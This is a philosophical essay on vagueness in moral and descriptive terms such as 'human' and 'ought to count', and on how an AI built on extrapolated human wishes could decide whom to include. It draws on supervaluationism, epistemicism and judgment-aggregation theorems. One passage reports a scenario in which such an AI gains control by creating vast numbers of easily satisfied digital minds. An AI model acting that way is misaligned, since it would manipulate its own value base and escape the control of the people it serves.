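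This stability undercuts Williamson's explanation of why boundaries are unknowable, which depends on semantic plasticity, the tendency of a word's meaning to shift with small changes in how people use it. If "ought to count" would have kept the same boundary despite such changes, the explanation does not apply to the belief that Vera ought to count.

Schoenfield finds the alternatives no better. On Sorensen's theory, an investigator has nothing to detect. But moral realists never supposed that people learn moral truths through causal contact with them, so the lack of contact explains nothing. Stephen Kearns and Ofra Magidor have some sympathy for the idea that something like a lottery fixes a vague word's exact reference, but Cheryl has no more reason to be guided by such a lottery than by a survey.

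Supervaluationists have the same trouble if they think usage has left several definitions of a moral word open and could have narrowed them down. Degree theorists who base degrees on how people talk presumably have it too. Schoenfield concludes that if robust realism is true and there is moral vagueness, the vagueness is in the world. It would remain even if speakers knew everything and had a perfect language. She doesn't defend vagueness in the world, and she allows that someone who can't believe in it could give up realism or moral vagueness instead.

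If she is right, CEV's designers cannot rely on extrapolation to settle who ought to count. Yudkowsky leaves several hard cases to what people would decide if they knew more and thought for longer. But when it is indeterminate in the world itself whether Vera ought to count, people cannot settle the question by learning more or thinking longer.

### In defence of hidden moral boundaries

In *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, Hawthorne (2022) replies that Schoenfield has misread Williamson. Williamson denies that there is an algorithm for working out meaning from use, so Cheryl could learn from the survey how people use "permissible" and be no closer to knowing where it stops applying.

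The reply works for Cheryl, but less well once a very capable AI is involved. Williamson leaves room for a far more capable being to know the answer in borderline cases, and Hawthorne adds that people might learn it from such a being if it had proved reliable on questions they could check. Suppose an AI worked out the rule that connects a word's use to its boundaries and told Cheryl what the survey implied. She would then be settling a moral question with facts about speech, which is what Schoenfield found absurd. Schoenfield would not object to an AI that identified what "permissible" refers to by finding out which property matters morally, but that would take moral knowledge, which usage data would not supply.

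Hawthorne also questions whether a perfectly stable moral word is vague at all. He discusses Tom Dougherty's comparison with "orangutan", which might refer to a natural kind even if people's use of the word fits that kind imperfectly. If "permissible" is similar, small changes in use would not change what it refers to. For a follower of Williamson, our uncertainty about Darryl would then be ordinary ignorance, as our uncertainty about whether some creature is conscious may be. The stability objection would therefore show that "permissible" is not vague in Williamson's sense, rather than that he explains its vagueness wrongly.

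This saves the theory by giving it less to explain. An AI with a stable moral instruction would still not know the one correct cutoff, and could still assign credences to the candidates. But to improve those credences, it would have to study ethics rather than how people talk.

The stability may also have limits. Hawthorne imagines the use of "morally good" changing little by little until the phrase means "made of gorgonzola cheese". At some point, a tiny change in use must change what the phrase refers to. There might also be several equally natural properties close together, none of which firmly fixes what the phrase refers to. Wen (2024), in *Towards a Realist Shifty Semantic Account of Moral Vagueness*, likewise offers realists a view on which the reference of vague moral words can shift, partly because of how people use them and partly because of factors outside speakers' control.

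Dougherty's *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, a handbook survey, raises two further difficulties. He describes a zygote growing in an artificial incubator, and someone who must end either its life or a cat's. If there is a hidden moral boundary, then at some point a microscopic change in the developing human makes it wrong to save the cat. Anyone who accepts this may start to doubt that the difference between permissible and impermissible is as important as it seemed. Likewise, somebody could lose her claim to be counted over one ten-thousandth of a body. It is easier to accept that so small a difference could decide whether the word "human" applies, since few people expect the exact boundary of an ordinary word to mark a great moral difference.

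The other difficulty is that moral facts are supposed to guide action, and some philosophers infer that every moral fact must be knowable. Vera might have a right to be counted, but no one could knowingly act on it. This is less worrying if an AI could discover this right, although people would then have to take the AI's word for who has moral standing.

### If moral words express attitudes

Expressivists think that a sentence such as "stealing is wrong" expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than describing a moral fact. They have their own reason to distrust Williamson's explanation, because one of their main arguments is that communities with very different moral views still disagree and do not merely use words differently.

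Gamester (2025), in *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness*, proposes that someone who thinks a moral question has no determinate answer thinks that the non-moral facts do not warrant a verdict either way, so further inquiry would be pointless. He then develops a test for determinacy. People can improve their moral outlook by their own standards, for example by becoming better informed or more consistent. A verdict is stable if it would survive every further improvement. A moral claim is determinately correct if it is the only stable verdict that any reasonable inquirer could reach. The question is indeterminate if inquirers could reach no stable verdict, or if different inquirers would reach different ones.

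Expressivists can combine this account with more than one theory of vagueness. Gamester can say that only determinate moral claims are true or false, which gives truth-value gaps. He can also equate a claim's degree of truth with the share of candidate definitions on which it is true. He can allow unknowable moral truths too, but only by tying them to unknowable non-moral facts. He likes this option least, because Darryl's case seems to stay unclear no matter how fully one describes the park, the child and the other adults.

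Gamester does not discuss AI, but his test closely resembles CEV, since both depend on what people would think after improving by their own standards. An AI could apply his test to Vera. If every extrapolated outlook included the view that she ought to count, she would determinately count. If the unenhanced stably excluded her and the enhanced stably included her, whether she counts would be indeterminate.

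The result depends on which outlooks are reasonable starting points, and Gamester deliberately leaves that open. So the designers still have to choose whom to consult. But this choice is easier than the original one, because the AI can consider where Vera's outlook would lead without first giving her a vote.

### Uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about values

The epistemicist AI averaged over the possible cutoffs. Williams would allow this only if its uncertainty was factual, not moral. To illustrate moral uncertainty, he imagines that Alpha can enter a simulation of her perfect life. Everyone knows what would happen to her there, but not how much it matters that her friends would not be real. On his account, people should do whatever has the highest expected value by the correct standard of value, even if they don't know which standard is correct.

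For the AI, the uncertainty is factual if it knows that all conscious beings ought to count and does not know whether Vera is conscious. It is moral if the AI knows everything about her mind and body but not whether living tissue gives someone a stronger claim. The difference can change what it should do. Take the small, reversible trial, policy C, which is worth 8 whatever the cutoff is, while A and B are each worth 10 at the cutoffs that favour them and 0 at the others. With equal credence in each cutoff:

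| The AI's uncertainty | A | B | C | What it ought to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 5.5 | 4.5 | 8 | C |
| Moral, and the correct cutoff is 5 or lower | 10 | 0 | 8 | A |
| Moral, and the correct cutoff is 6 or higher | 0 | 10 | 8 | B |

If the uncertainty is moral, the trial is never the policy the AI ought to choose, and the AI cannot tell which of the other two it ought to choose. Dunaway's rule of maximising expected moral value avoids this result because it also averages over uncertainty that comes from moral words. Under this rule, the AI would choose the trial in every row. That seems better for an AI whose mistakes could affect everyone, and it is a reason against ignoring moral uncertainty altogether.

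The wording of the instruction affects which kind of uncertainty the AI has. It seems that "serve living humans" leaves only factual uncertainty, while "serve everyone who ought to count" brings in moral uncertainty. But a moral rule can contain an ordinary vague word. If the AI knew that all and only humans ought to count, its doubt about Vera would come from the word "human", and it could average as before. A designer who wants the AI to be able to choose a cautious compromise therefore has some reason to make the moral decision herself and give the AI an instruction that uses a descriptive word.

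Averaging does not require Williamson's theory, either. For those who want to treat moral borderline cases as ordinary uncertainty, Williams recommends the view he developed with Elizabeth Barnes that the world itself can be unsettled. Barnes and Cameron apply it to the future. It may be unsettled whether floods will stop the trains tomorrow, yet people can be uncertain about this in the normal way. On such a view, a moral word could keep the same reference even if people used it differently, and the AI could still use credences.

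### Counting sentient beings instead

Designers could also name the feature they think gives someone a moral claim. Moret would extrapolate the wishes of all sentient beings, those that can have good or bad experiences, including animals and any digital minds. He compares including only humans to including only men, or only the chief executive of the company that builds the AI. Those left out would be safe only to the extent that those included turned out to care about them. Moret thinks the danger is greater for animals and digital minds, because people have treated animals so badly and because digital minds would be easy to copy, so they could suffer in enormous numbers.

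On this proposal, Vera and the other 19 borderline people would almost certainly be in the base, whether or not they are human. The AI would also have to count the animals and the beings at stage 11, so the totals of 65 and 56 would no longer decide the vote.

Moret points out that an AI serving everyone who would exist after it acted could gain control by creating huge numbers of digital minds with easily satisfied wishes. He would therefore have it serve only those who exist when it acts, and add new beings once they exist. He is also unsure whether anybody should try to build such an AI. One that valued digital minds but misjudged their suffering might create vast numbers of miserable ones, and trying to build it might provoke a backlash from people who wanted it to serve only humans.

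"Sentient" may also have borderline cases, among simple animals and computer programs. Perhaps consciousness has a sharp natural boundary, as Hawthorne is tempted to think, and we just don't know where it is. Even then, Moret's test for membership would be vague, because he includes anything with a "non-negligible chance" of being sentient. A chance of one in ten is not negligible, and it hardly seems that lowering a non-negligible chance by one in a billion could make it negligible. But 100 million such steps would reduce one in ten to zero.

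Moret sets a low threshold for including beings because some chance of harming a being is worse than no chance. This resembles McBrayer's argument about the building, and it has the same weakness when including a being also affects everyone else. Moret answers Yudkowsky's worry about what extrapolated animals might want by saying that predators' violent wishes would count for little against their victims' overwhelming wish not to suffer. That is a good answer where terrible suffering is at stake, but it doesn't help with a close choice between two tolerable policies, where adding beings with a one in a thousand chance of being sentient could decide the outcome.

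## Can many definitions of "human" be combined into one complete and consistent answer?

The definitions in the voting table differ only in how much enhancement they allow, but people might also define "human" by different features. On an ancestry definition, a person is human if her parents were. On a biological definition, she is human if most of her body and brain is living human tissue. On a psychological definition, she is human if she thinks and feels much as ordinary people do.

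These definitions can conflict when applied to two people, Ana and Ben, who both had human parents. Ana's body is almost entirely natural, but a small implant has changed her mind so much that ordinary people cannot understand her. Ben has replaced nearly all of his body and brain with artificial parts, but he thinks and feels just as he did before.

Suppose that, of the 20 borderline people in the original vote, ten are in Ana's condition and ten are in Ben's. All 20 favour B, and the unenhanced still favour A by 56 to 45, so B wins only if the extrapolation base includes both groups.

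| Definition | Is Ana human? | Is Ben human? | Are both human? | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestry | Yes | Yes | Yes | B, by 65 to 56 |
| Biology | Yes | No | No | A, by 56 to 55 |
| Psychology | No | Yes | No | A, by 56 to 55 |
| Majority of definitions | Yes | Yes | No | A |

An AI that followed the majority of definitions on every question would contradict itself. It would accept that Ana is human and that Ben is human, but deny that both are. It could avoid this by following the majority on fewer questions. If it follows the majority on who is a member and then works out the winner from the resulting base, the base includes both groups and B wins. If it follows the majority on the outcome, A wins, because A wins under two of the three definitions.

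Lawyers know this pattern as the doctrinal paradox. In *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, List (2002) describes three judges who must decide whether a defendant broke a contract. He is liable only if he did a certain thing and had an obligation not to do it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. Each point therefore has the support of two judges, but two judges also find him not liable. List and Pettit, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the problem is general rather than specific to majority voting.

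### Five conditions on a combining rule

*Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (List, Egré and Dietrich, 2026) applies this mathematics to vagueness, with admissible precisifications in place of judges. In Chase's earlier voting theory, set out in *Voting and vagueness*, speakers vote for precisifications, and a statement is true if it holds on enough of them. List and colleagues ask more generally which rules are good for getting from truth on each precisification to truth overall.

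The model starts with a finite set of sentences, *X*, and *n* definitions of "human", where *n* is at least 2. *X* contains the negation of each of its sentences and the conjunction of any two. For each definition *i*, *T*ᵢ is the set of sentences in *X* that are true on that definition. Each *T*ᵢ is classical, meaning that it is consistent and, for every sentence in *X*, contains either the sentence or its negation. A combining rule takes the list *T*₁, ..., *T*ₙ and returns a set *T* of sentences that are true overall. *T* may have gaps, where it contains neither a sentence nor its negation, or gluts, where it contains both.

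List and colleagues propose five conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule works whatever the definitions imply about particular people. Exactly: it returns a *T* for every list of classical sets *T*₁, ..., *T*ₙ.
- *Consequence-closed truth.* Anything that follows from overall truths is true overall. Exactly: if *T* entails a sentence in *X*, then *T* contains that sentence.
- *Global unanimity preservation.* If the definitions agree about everything, the rule does not overturn their answer. Exactly: if *T*₁ = *T*₂ = ... = *T*ₙ, then *T* is that same set.
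- *Sentence-wise independence.* Whether a sentence is true overall depends only on which definitions it is true on. Exactly: if a sentence is true on the same definitions in two lists, then it is in the *T* for both lists or in neither.
- *Sensitivity.* Every definition can make some difference. Exactly: for each definition, there are two lists that differ only in that definition's set and give different *T*s.

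They prove (Theorem 1) that the only rule that meets all five conditions is supervaluationism, which counts a sentence as true if it is true on every definition.

Theorem 2 replaces consequence-closed truth with rejection-closed truth, which means that if the negations of all the sentences outside *T* entail the negation of some sentence, then that sentence is outside *T* too. For example, if neither "Ana is human" nor "Ben is human" is true overall, then "at least one of them is human" cannot be true overall either. With this change, the only rule left is subvaluationism, which counts a sentence as true if it is true on at least one definition.

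No rule that meets unrestricted domain, global unanimity preservation, sentence-wise independence and sensitivity can always return a classical *T* (Theorem 3). A classical *T* is both consequence-closed and rejection-closed, so the rule would have to be both supervaluationism and subvaluationism, which give different results whenever two definitions disagree.

Without sensitivity, *T* can be classical, but by Theorem 4 the rule must then use a single definition in every possible case, counting as true whatever is true on that definition. Social choice theorists call this a dictatorship.

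| Rule | Ana is human | Ben is human | Both are human | At least one is human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervaluationism | Neither | Neither | Neither | True |
| Subvaluationism | True and false | True and false | True and false | True |
| Biology alone | True | False | False | True |

List and colleagues connect Theorem 4 with epistemicism, since Williamson also holds that one of the seemingly acceptable definitions is the correct one. But the theorem gives epistemicism little support, because a supervaluationist can accept it and conclude that overall truth isn't classical. The theorem also doesn't help anyone find the correct definition, and people sometimes have to choose one. In a nineteenth-century New York case that List and colleagues mention, an inspector of fish oil demanded 75 dollars for inspecting three casks of whale oil. The court used the colloquial meaning of "fish", which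 included whales, and made the defendant pay.

The same theorem about judgements yields Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, because a ranking of policies is a set of judgements of the form "A is better than B". Arrow showed that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a few modest conditions unless one person's ranking always prevails. So an AI that had settled who was in the base could face the same problem again when it combined their wishes.

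### Why the conditions leave so little room

The proof uses the idea of a winning coalition. A set of definitions is a winning coalition for a sentence if the sentence is true overall whenever it is true on exactly those definitions. Because of sentence-wise independence, the winning coalitions for each sentence completely determine the rule.

A winning coalition for one sentence is a winning coalition for the others too. Suppose ancestry and biology form a winning coalition for "Ana is human". If Ana is human on exactly those two definitions and Ben is human on none, "Ana is human" is true overall. "Ana or Ben is human" follows from it, so that is also true overall, and it is true on exactly the same two definitions. Now suppose instead that Ana is human on no definition and Ben is human on exactly those two. "Ana or Ben is human" has the same support as before, so it is still true overall.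 "Ana is not human" is true on every definition, so it is also true overall. Together these entail "Ben is human", so ancestry and biology form a winning coalition for that sentence too.

Adding definitions to a winning coalition gives another winning coalition, for a similar reason. The overlap of two winning coalitions must also win, which rules out majority voting. Suppose ancestry and biology win together, and so do ancestry and psychology. Then Ana and Ben are each human overall, so "Ana and Ben are both human" must be true overall. That sentence is true only on ancestry, so ancestry must be a winning coalition by itself. Under majority voting, biology and psychology also win together. That coalition has no overlap with ancestry, so the empty coalition would have to win too, and a sentence that was false on every definition would be true overall.

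If there are finitely many definitions, the overlap of all the winning coalitions is itself a winning coalition with at least one member. A sentence is true overall if and only if it is true on every definition in this core group. Sensitivity requires the core group to include every definition, which gives supervaluationism. If *T* must instead be classical, the core group can have only one member, because a sentence that was true on one member and false on another would have no overall truth value.

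List and colleagues also have a version of the result for a single fixed list of definitions. It addresses the objection that an AI has to deal with one list and one set of people, not every possible combination. This version replaces independence with the requirement that two sentences have the same overall status if they are true on exactly the same definitions. It also requires *T* to be consistent and consequence-closed, and each definition to be decisive for some pair of sentences. Supervaluationism is again the only rule that qualifies. The objection also seems weak because further surgery can change which definitions a person meets, and the AI should not need a new rule each time.

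If there are infinitely many definitions, as there would be if the cutoff could be any percentage of artificial parts, Theorems 1 to 3 still hold but Theorem 4 does not. For example, a rule could count a sentence as true if it is true on all but finitely many definitions. The overlap of any two of this rule's winning coalitions is also a winning coalition, but no definition belongs to all of them, so there is no core group. This rule leaves gaps. Mathematicians can prove that there are similar rules with no gaps and no dictator, but the proof uses the axiom of choice and nobody can construct an example, so an AI could not apply one. List and colleagues leave open what such rules would mean for epistemicism.

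### What the AI could give up

Dropping unanimity is hardly worth considering, since it mainly allows rules that ignore the definitions altogether. If the AI drops sensitivity and doesn't require classical truth, it can discard some definitions and apply supervaluationism or subvaluationism to the rest. The remaining options are to drop consequence-closed truth, independence or unrestricted domain.

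An AI that gives up consequence-closed truth can accept sentences that are true on a large enough share of the definitions. List and colleagues do not discuss rules that return degrees of truth, but these shares could serve as degrees, as they do for Iacona and Iaquinto when all the definitions have equal weight. "Ana is human" and "Ben is human" are then each true to degree 2/3, "both are human" to degree 1/3, and "at least one is human" to degree 1. These degrees are consistent with one another, and every definition affects them. The problem returns when the AI uses a threshold to decide who counts as human. If it accepts every sentence with a degree above 1/2, it is using majority rule, and it accepts that Ana is human, that Ben is human, and that they are not both human.

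Theorem 6 gives a threshold high enough to prevent this. A set of sentences is minimally inconsistent if it is inconsistent but removing any one sentence would make it consistent. If the largest such set in *X* has *k* sentences, accepting only sentences that are true on more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the definitions never leads to a contradiction. For example, "Ana is human", "Ben is human" and "they are not both human" form a minimally inconsistent set of three. If no such set in *X* is larger, a sentence must be true on more than 2/3 of the definitions to be accepted. If all three sentences met that threshold, at least one definition would make all of them true, which is impossible because they are inconsistent.

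With only three definitions, more than 2/3 means all of them, so the AI is back to supervaluationism. In the row of eleven cutoffs, the threshold has to be even higher. "Stage 4 is not the last human stage" is true on ten of the eleven cutoffs, or about 91 percent, and the same goes for every other stage from 0 to 10. An AI with a 90 percent threshold would accept all eleven of these sentences, along with "Some stage is the last human stage." These twelve sentences are minimally inconsistent, so the threshold must be above 11/12, which again requires all the cutoffs to agree. High thresholds also leave most borderline people undecided, and those are the people the AI was trying to classify.

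Sentence-wise independence is a more natural condition to give up. It requires the AI to decide whether Ana and Ben are both human without considering its own verdict on each of them, which seems perverse. List and colleagues describe three kinds of rule that drop this condition.

**Premise-based rules** take a majority vote on some chosen sentences and infer the rest. Voting on members is a rule of this kind, and it makes B the winner. Voting only on outcomes, which List calls a conclusion-based procedure, makes A the winner. *Optimal Truth-Tracking Rules for the Aggregation of Incomplete Judgments* discusses studies that compared the two procedures and found that the premise-based one usually tracks the truth better. But those studies concern people trying to discover a fact, and for a supervaluationist there is no fact about whether Ana is human. *Inferential collective self-knowledge*,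 which is about how groups form beliefs, calls the choice of premises "a somewhat arbitrary decision".

**Priority rules** go through the sentences in a fixed order. The AI decides each one by majority vote unless its earlier verdicts already settle it. If it starts with Ana and Ben, it admits both. If it starts with "both are human", it rejects that sentence, admits whichever of the two it considers next, and must then exclude the other. The order of the sentences can therefore determine whether someone is included in the base.

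**Distance-based rules**, which Gabriella Pigozzi introduced for this purpose in 2006, choose the consistent answer that disagrees least with the definitions in total. As *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) notes, several answers may be equally close, in which case the AI also needs a tie-breaking rule. The outcome also depends on which sentences the AI counts:

| Sentences counted | Admit both | Admit only Ana | Admit only Ben | Admit neither |
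|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ana is human", "Ben is human" | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| The same, plus "both are human" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| The same, plus "B is the correct output" | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The numbers are total disagreements, so lower is better. With two sentences, the AI admits both groups and B wins. With three, there is a three-way tie. With four, the AI admits only one group, and A wins whichever group that is. Yet the added sentences contain no new information about Ana or Ben.

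Another way to drop independence is to accept an incomplete answer. In Strong Kleene logic, a three-valued theory of the kind that Fine rejected, simple sentences have the same status as in supervaluationism, but a compound sentence's status depends on the status of its parts. "At least one is human" then has no truth value, although it is true on every definition. An "or" statement can no longer be true without a true part, but the AI gets even less information than it does from supervaluationism.

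Of these rules, voting on members seems to suit the AI best, because it can use one base for many decisions. An AI that voted on each outcome separately might act as though Ana were human on Monday and not on Tuesday. But voting on members can result in a policy that loses under most of the definitions, as B does here.

### Asking people instead of definitions

Perhaps the AI should combine people's opinions about who is human. Kasher and Rubinstein, in *On the Question "Who is a J?"*, study how a society might decide which of its members belong to some group. They characterise three methods: each person decides for herself whether she belongs, one person decides for everybody, or someone belongs if all the members of an oligarchy agree that she does. The first method would admit any machine at stage 11 that called itself human.

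*A Proof for 'Who is a J' Impossibility Theorem* (Saporiti, 2011) gives a direct proof of an impossibility theorem that applies here too. Any method of combining opinions about who belongs to a group is dictatorial, or it violates consensus (if everyone agrees about someone, so does the result) or independence (someone's status depends only on opinions about her). The theorem assumes that each person thinks the group has at least one member and at least one non-member, and that the result must also have at least one of each. Majority voting can fail this requirement, because if three people each count only themselves as members, nobody gets a majority.

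This theorem is less of a problem for the AI than it seems. If everyone agrees that the unenhanced are human and that beings at stage 11 are not, a majority vote on each person will always classify some as human and others as not. But if the AI also asks whether Ana and Ben are both human, opinions can conflict in the same way as definitions. The AI would also need to know whose opinions to collect, which is close to the original question of who counts as human.

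Allowing people to answer in degrees helps only partly. Fioravanti and Tohmé (2019), in *Fuzzy Group Identification Problems*, let each person assign everyone a degree of membership from 0 to 1. If each person's opinions, and the result, must include someone with degree 1 and someone with degree 0, dictatorship is still the only method that satisfies consensus and independence. If the requirement is only that not everyone has degree 1 and not everyone has degree 0, other methods also satisfy both, including simple averaging.

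### The median cutoff

Giving up unrestricted domain looks more promising when definitions differ only in one cutoff. People at stage 5 count as human under six of the eleven cutoffs, and people at stage 6 under only five. A majority vote at each stage therefore includes everyone up to stage 5 and excludes everyone from stage 6 onwards, as the median cutoff of 5 does. This excludes Vera, and A wins by 56 to 55.

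List's 2002 paper explains why the majority gives a consistent answer here. He calls a group of judges unidimensionally aligned if they can stand in a row so that, for each sentence, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. *Majority voting on restricted domains* (Dietrich and List 2010) shows that, under this condition, the majority's verdicts match the middle judge's when the number of judges is odd. This is because any majority that starts at one end of the row must include the middle judge. Since the middle judge's verdicts are complete and consistent, the majority's are too. List and colleagues suggest that definitions of a single vague word might line up in this way.

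However, this works only if the AI votes on simple sentences such as "stage 3 is human". That sentence holds at eight of the eleven cutoffs and "stage 7 is not human" holds at seven, but "stage 3 is human and stage 7 is not" holds at only four, those from 3 to 6, and is false at the cutoffs on both sides of them. The AI must therefore vote on the simple sentences and infer the rest, or adopt the median cutoff as its definition. Either way, it gives up sentence-wise independence for compound sentences.

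LMU's *How groups make good decisions* (2026) describes a new study in which List and Dietrich find that the median resists outliers and is harder to manipulate than some alternatives. If people proposed cutoffs for "human", someone who favoured 8 could not raise a median of 5 by pretending to favour 10. The article also describes a contest at an agricultural fair, analysed by Francis Galton in 1907, in which almost 800 people guessed the weight of an ox and the median guess was surprisingly close. But that guess was accurate because the ox had a weight and enough people guessed independently. Speakers learn the word "human" from one another, so their cutoffs are probably not independent, and according to supervaluationism there is no correct cutoff to estimate.

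The median also depends on which cutoffs are admissible. If a cutoff of 0 is too strict to be admissible, ten cutoffs remain, from 1 to 10. Vera is human on five of them and not on the other five, so neither answer has a majority. If a cutoff of 1 is also too strict, the median is 6, and B wins by 57 to 56.

Even with a single row of cutoffs, voting on members and voting on outcomes can give different results. They give the same result in the original vote because B wins only at the high cutoffs. Suppose instead that the unenhanced favour A by 51 to 50, the two people at stage 4 favour B, the two at stage 7 favour A, and the other borderline people abstain.

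| Cutoff | Votes for A | Votes for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 51 | 50 | A |
| 4 to 6 | 51 | 52 | B |
| 7 to 10 | 53 | 52 | A |

The median cutoff is still 5, so B wins if the AI votes on members. But A wins at eight of the eleven cutoffs, so A wins if the AI votes on outcomes.

### Definitions that do not line up

There may be no middle definition among ancestry, biology and psychology. We can add a third person, Cara, whom engineers grew from living human cells. She has no parents, but her body is natural and she thinks and feels like anyone else.

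| Definition | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestry | In | In | Out |
| Biology | In | Out | In |
| Psychology | Out | In | In |
| Majority | In | In | In |

Each of the three definitions excludes one person whom the other two admit. Whichever definition is in the middle of the row, the person it excludes is therefore admitted by the definitions at both ends, so the three definitions are not aligned, even for simple sentences. If the AI takes a majority vote on each person, it admits all three people, although no definition does. It then has to reject the sentence "at least one of the three is not human", which is true on every definition.

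Taking medians doesn't help either. In *Collective Intelligence through Aggregation* (2026), List and Dietrich point out that averages and medians can also be inconsistent when questions are connected. In the original case of Ana and Ben, the number of people in Ana's condition who are in the base is 10, 10 or 0, depending on the definition, so the median is 10. For people in Ben's condition, the number is 10, 0 or 10, so the median is again 10. The totals for both groups together are 20, 10 and 10, so the median total is also 10, even though the two separate medians add up to 20. If the AI adds the separate medians, B wins by 65 to 56, but if it uses the median total, A wins by 56 to 55.

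How often contradictions arise depends on how the views differ. In *Inconsistent Belief Aggregation in Diverse and Polarised Groups*, Kopecky and Betz simulated groups that took a majority vote on each sentence separately. High diversity of opinion created a significant risk of inconsistency, but polarisation did not. The same may be true of definitions. If most of them fall into two opposed camps, the majority can follow the larger camp and be just as consistent. Definitions based on ancestry, biology and psychology are more like a diverse group, because each pair agrees about one person whom the third classifies differently.

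## Does every theory end in a sharp line, and may the designers simply choose one?

The voting example contains two sharp lines. Everyone at stage 0 is clearly human, everyone at stage 11 is clearly not, and everyone in between is borderline. A real population would also include people whom nobody could confidently call either clearly human or borderline. This is higher-order vagueness, which Bolton (2018), in *Higher-Order Vagueness*, describes as vagueness about where the effects of vagueness start and stop.

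Higher-order vagueness revives the sorites paradox. If replacing one ten-thousandth of a body cannot turn a human into something else, it hardly seems able to turn a clear human into a borderline one. A theorist could add another group between the clear cases and the borderline ones, but that group would have edges too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that adding any finite number of intermediate statuses only postpones the problem.

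Some philosophers think the higher levels of vagueness are an illusion. Diana Raffman points out that people don't ordinarily talk about borderline borderline cases. Defenders reply that people also avoid sentences that repeat the word "know", because they are confusing, though still meaningful. Bolton, who is six feet tall, wonders whether he is a borderline borderline case of "tall", but he finds it hard to imagine calling anyone a millionth-order one. The AI would have trouble well before the millionth order, since it needs to know whether to treat somebody as a borderline case at all.

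### Where each theory meets the edge

For an epistemicist, borderline cases are the ones we cannot know about, so the problem arises at the edge of what we can know. Suppose the last human stage is 6, and someone can know a stage is human only if the next stage is human too. People can then know that every stage up to 5 is human. By the same rule, they can know that they know this only up to stage 4, and each further level of knowledge lowers the limit by one more stage. Epistemicists can accept this calmly because they already accept one hidden boundary, and the edge of knowledge is another that we can't locate.

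An epistemicist AI also has a practical advantage, because its credences can shrink gradually. The earlier calculation gave no credence to a cutoff of 11. If the AI gave it a credence of 0.001 instead, the expected losses would barely change unless a mistake there were enormously harmful.

Supervaluationists face the problem because "admissible" is itself vague. Suppose cutoffs 2 to 5 are certainly admissible, cutoffs above 6 certainly are not, and cutoff 6 is doubtful. If cutoff 6 is inadmissible, policy A is better on every admissible definition and the AI should choose it. If cutoff 6 is admissible, neither policy is the correct output, and the AI needs one of the disputed rules for choosing under indeterminacy. So it may be unclear which procedure the AI should follow, as well as which policy it should choose.

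Keefe replies that "admissible" is itself vague, so a supervaluationist need not say exactly which definitions qualify. Her metalanguage, the language she uses to talk about vague words, is also vague. Collins, in *On the Borders of Vagueness and the Vagueness of Borders*, argues that her theory still fails to accommodate higher-order vagueness. Keefe's general idea seems right, though. Bolton thinks no theory of vagueness should be able to specify precisely, case by case, how a word goes from applying to not applying.

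Another reply is to repeat the word "determinately". In the logic that Bolton sets out, each sharp definition has a set of admissible definitions, and a statement is determinately true on a definition if it is true on every definition in that set. Suppose the set for each cutoff contains only that cutoff and its immediate neighbours. The set for cutoff 4 is then cutoffs 3, 4 and 5, which all include stage 3, so stage 3 is determinately human on cutoff 4. But the set for cutoff 3 contains cutoff 2, which leaves stage 3 out, so stage 3 is not determinately human on cutoff 3. Because cutoff 3 is in the set for cutoff 4, stage 3 is not determinately determinately human on cutoff 4. This lets a supervaluationist say that someone is a clear case without being clearly a clear case.

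But a sharp line reappears if we keep repeating "determinately". Each repetition removes one more cutoff on which the statement about stage 1 holds, and after ten repetitions none is left. The statement about stage 0 holds however often we repeat the word, because every cutoff includes stage 0. This leaves an exact boundary between stage 0, which is human at every level, and stage 1, which is not.

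Degree theorists face the problem of a sharp line where complete truth ends. A man with a pacemaker is human to degree 1 and Vera is not, so someone in the row of 10,001 people is the last with degree 1. *The problem of artificial precision in theories of vagueness* (2013) distinguishes this problem from the objection that exact degrees are too precise for vague words. Collins hopes fuzzy logic can avoid indefensible borders, but it still has this one unless "true to degree 1" is also vague.

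The border does little harm if the AI adds up degrees. In the long row, the first person below degree 1 might be human to degree 0.9999, so she would lose one ten-thousandth of a vote. But she would lose her whole vote if the AI gave votes only to people who are human to degree 1.

### Doubts about borderline cases

Bolton discusses Mark Sainsbury's invented word "child*", which applies to anyone aged 16 or younger, does not apply to anyone aged 18 or over, and is undefined for everyone else. No single birthday turns a child* into a non-child*, yet the word is precise because its definition fixes exactly which people are left undecided. The voting example treats "human" in the same way. A designer who told an AI that stage 0 counts as human, stage 11 does not, and the rest are undecided would have replaced a vague word with a precise one that has three categories.

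Bolton suggests that a word's vagueness depends on whether competent speakers could agree on how to apply it, and concludes that borderline cases are not what makes it vague. On his account, every vague word has some gradual series that these speakers would not consistently sort into the things it applies to, the things it doesn't, and the rest, even after every possible investigation. When he showed people a sheet of colours running from red to orange, some insisted that they had found the last red shade. He doesn't think this makes them incompetent with "red", but other people might not agree with their line, and they themselves might draw it elsewhere next time.

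Fine has a more drastic argument, which Bolton reconstructs. Give the twelve stages any statuses you like ("human", "borderline", "not determinately borderline" and so on), provided that they are consistent with stage 0 being human and stage 11 not being human. Then take each stage in turn:

1. Ask whether you could consistently add that this stage is human, determinately human, determinately determinately human, and so on without end. If so, add all of that.
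2. If not, ask the same about "not human", and add that if you can.
3. If you can add neither, add that the stage has neither of these unlimited statuses.

Every stage ends up in exactly one of three groups, so the statuses you began with, whatever they were, did not rule out a sharp division. Fine thinks a description of a vague word should rule one out, and concludes that vagueness is impossible if it is a matter of the statuses of individual cases.

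Bolton does not find the proof conclusive, because it relies on the rule that any assumption leading to a contradiction must be rejected, and some theories of vagueness give up that rule. Supervaluationists often do so once "determinately" is in the language. But he reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. He argues that no theory of what vague words mean can be strictly correct, although one may still be the best for a given purpose.

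Fine's own solution, from his later work, is that a case is borderline only in relation to a range of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares borderline status, on this view, to the bubble in a spirit level. Someone who judges every stage in turn must suspend judgement somewhere, but not at any particular stage. This view fits how people judge such a row, but it gives a designer little help, because she has to decide in advance at which stages the AI will stop and ask.

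### Why a running program has exact boundaries

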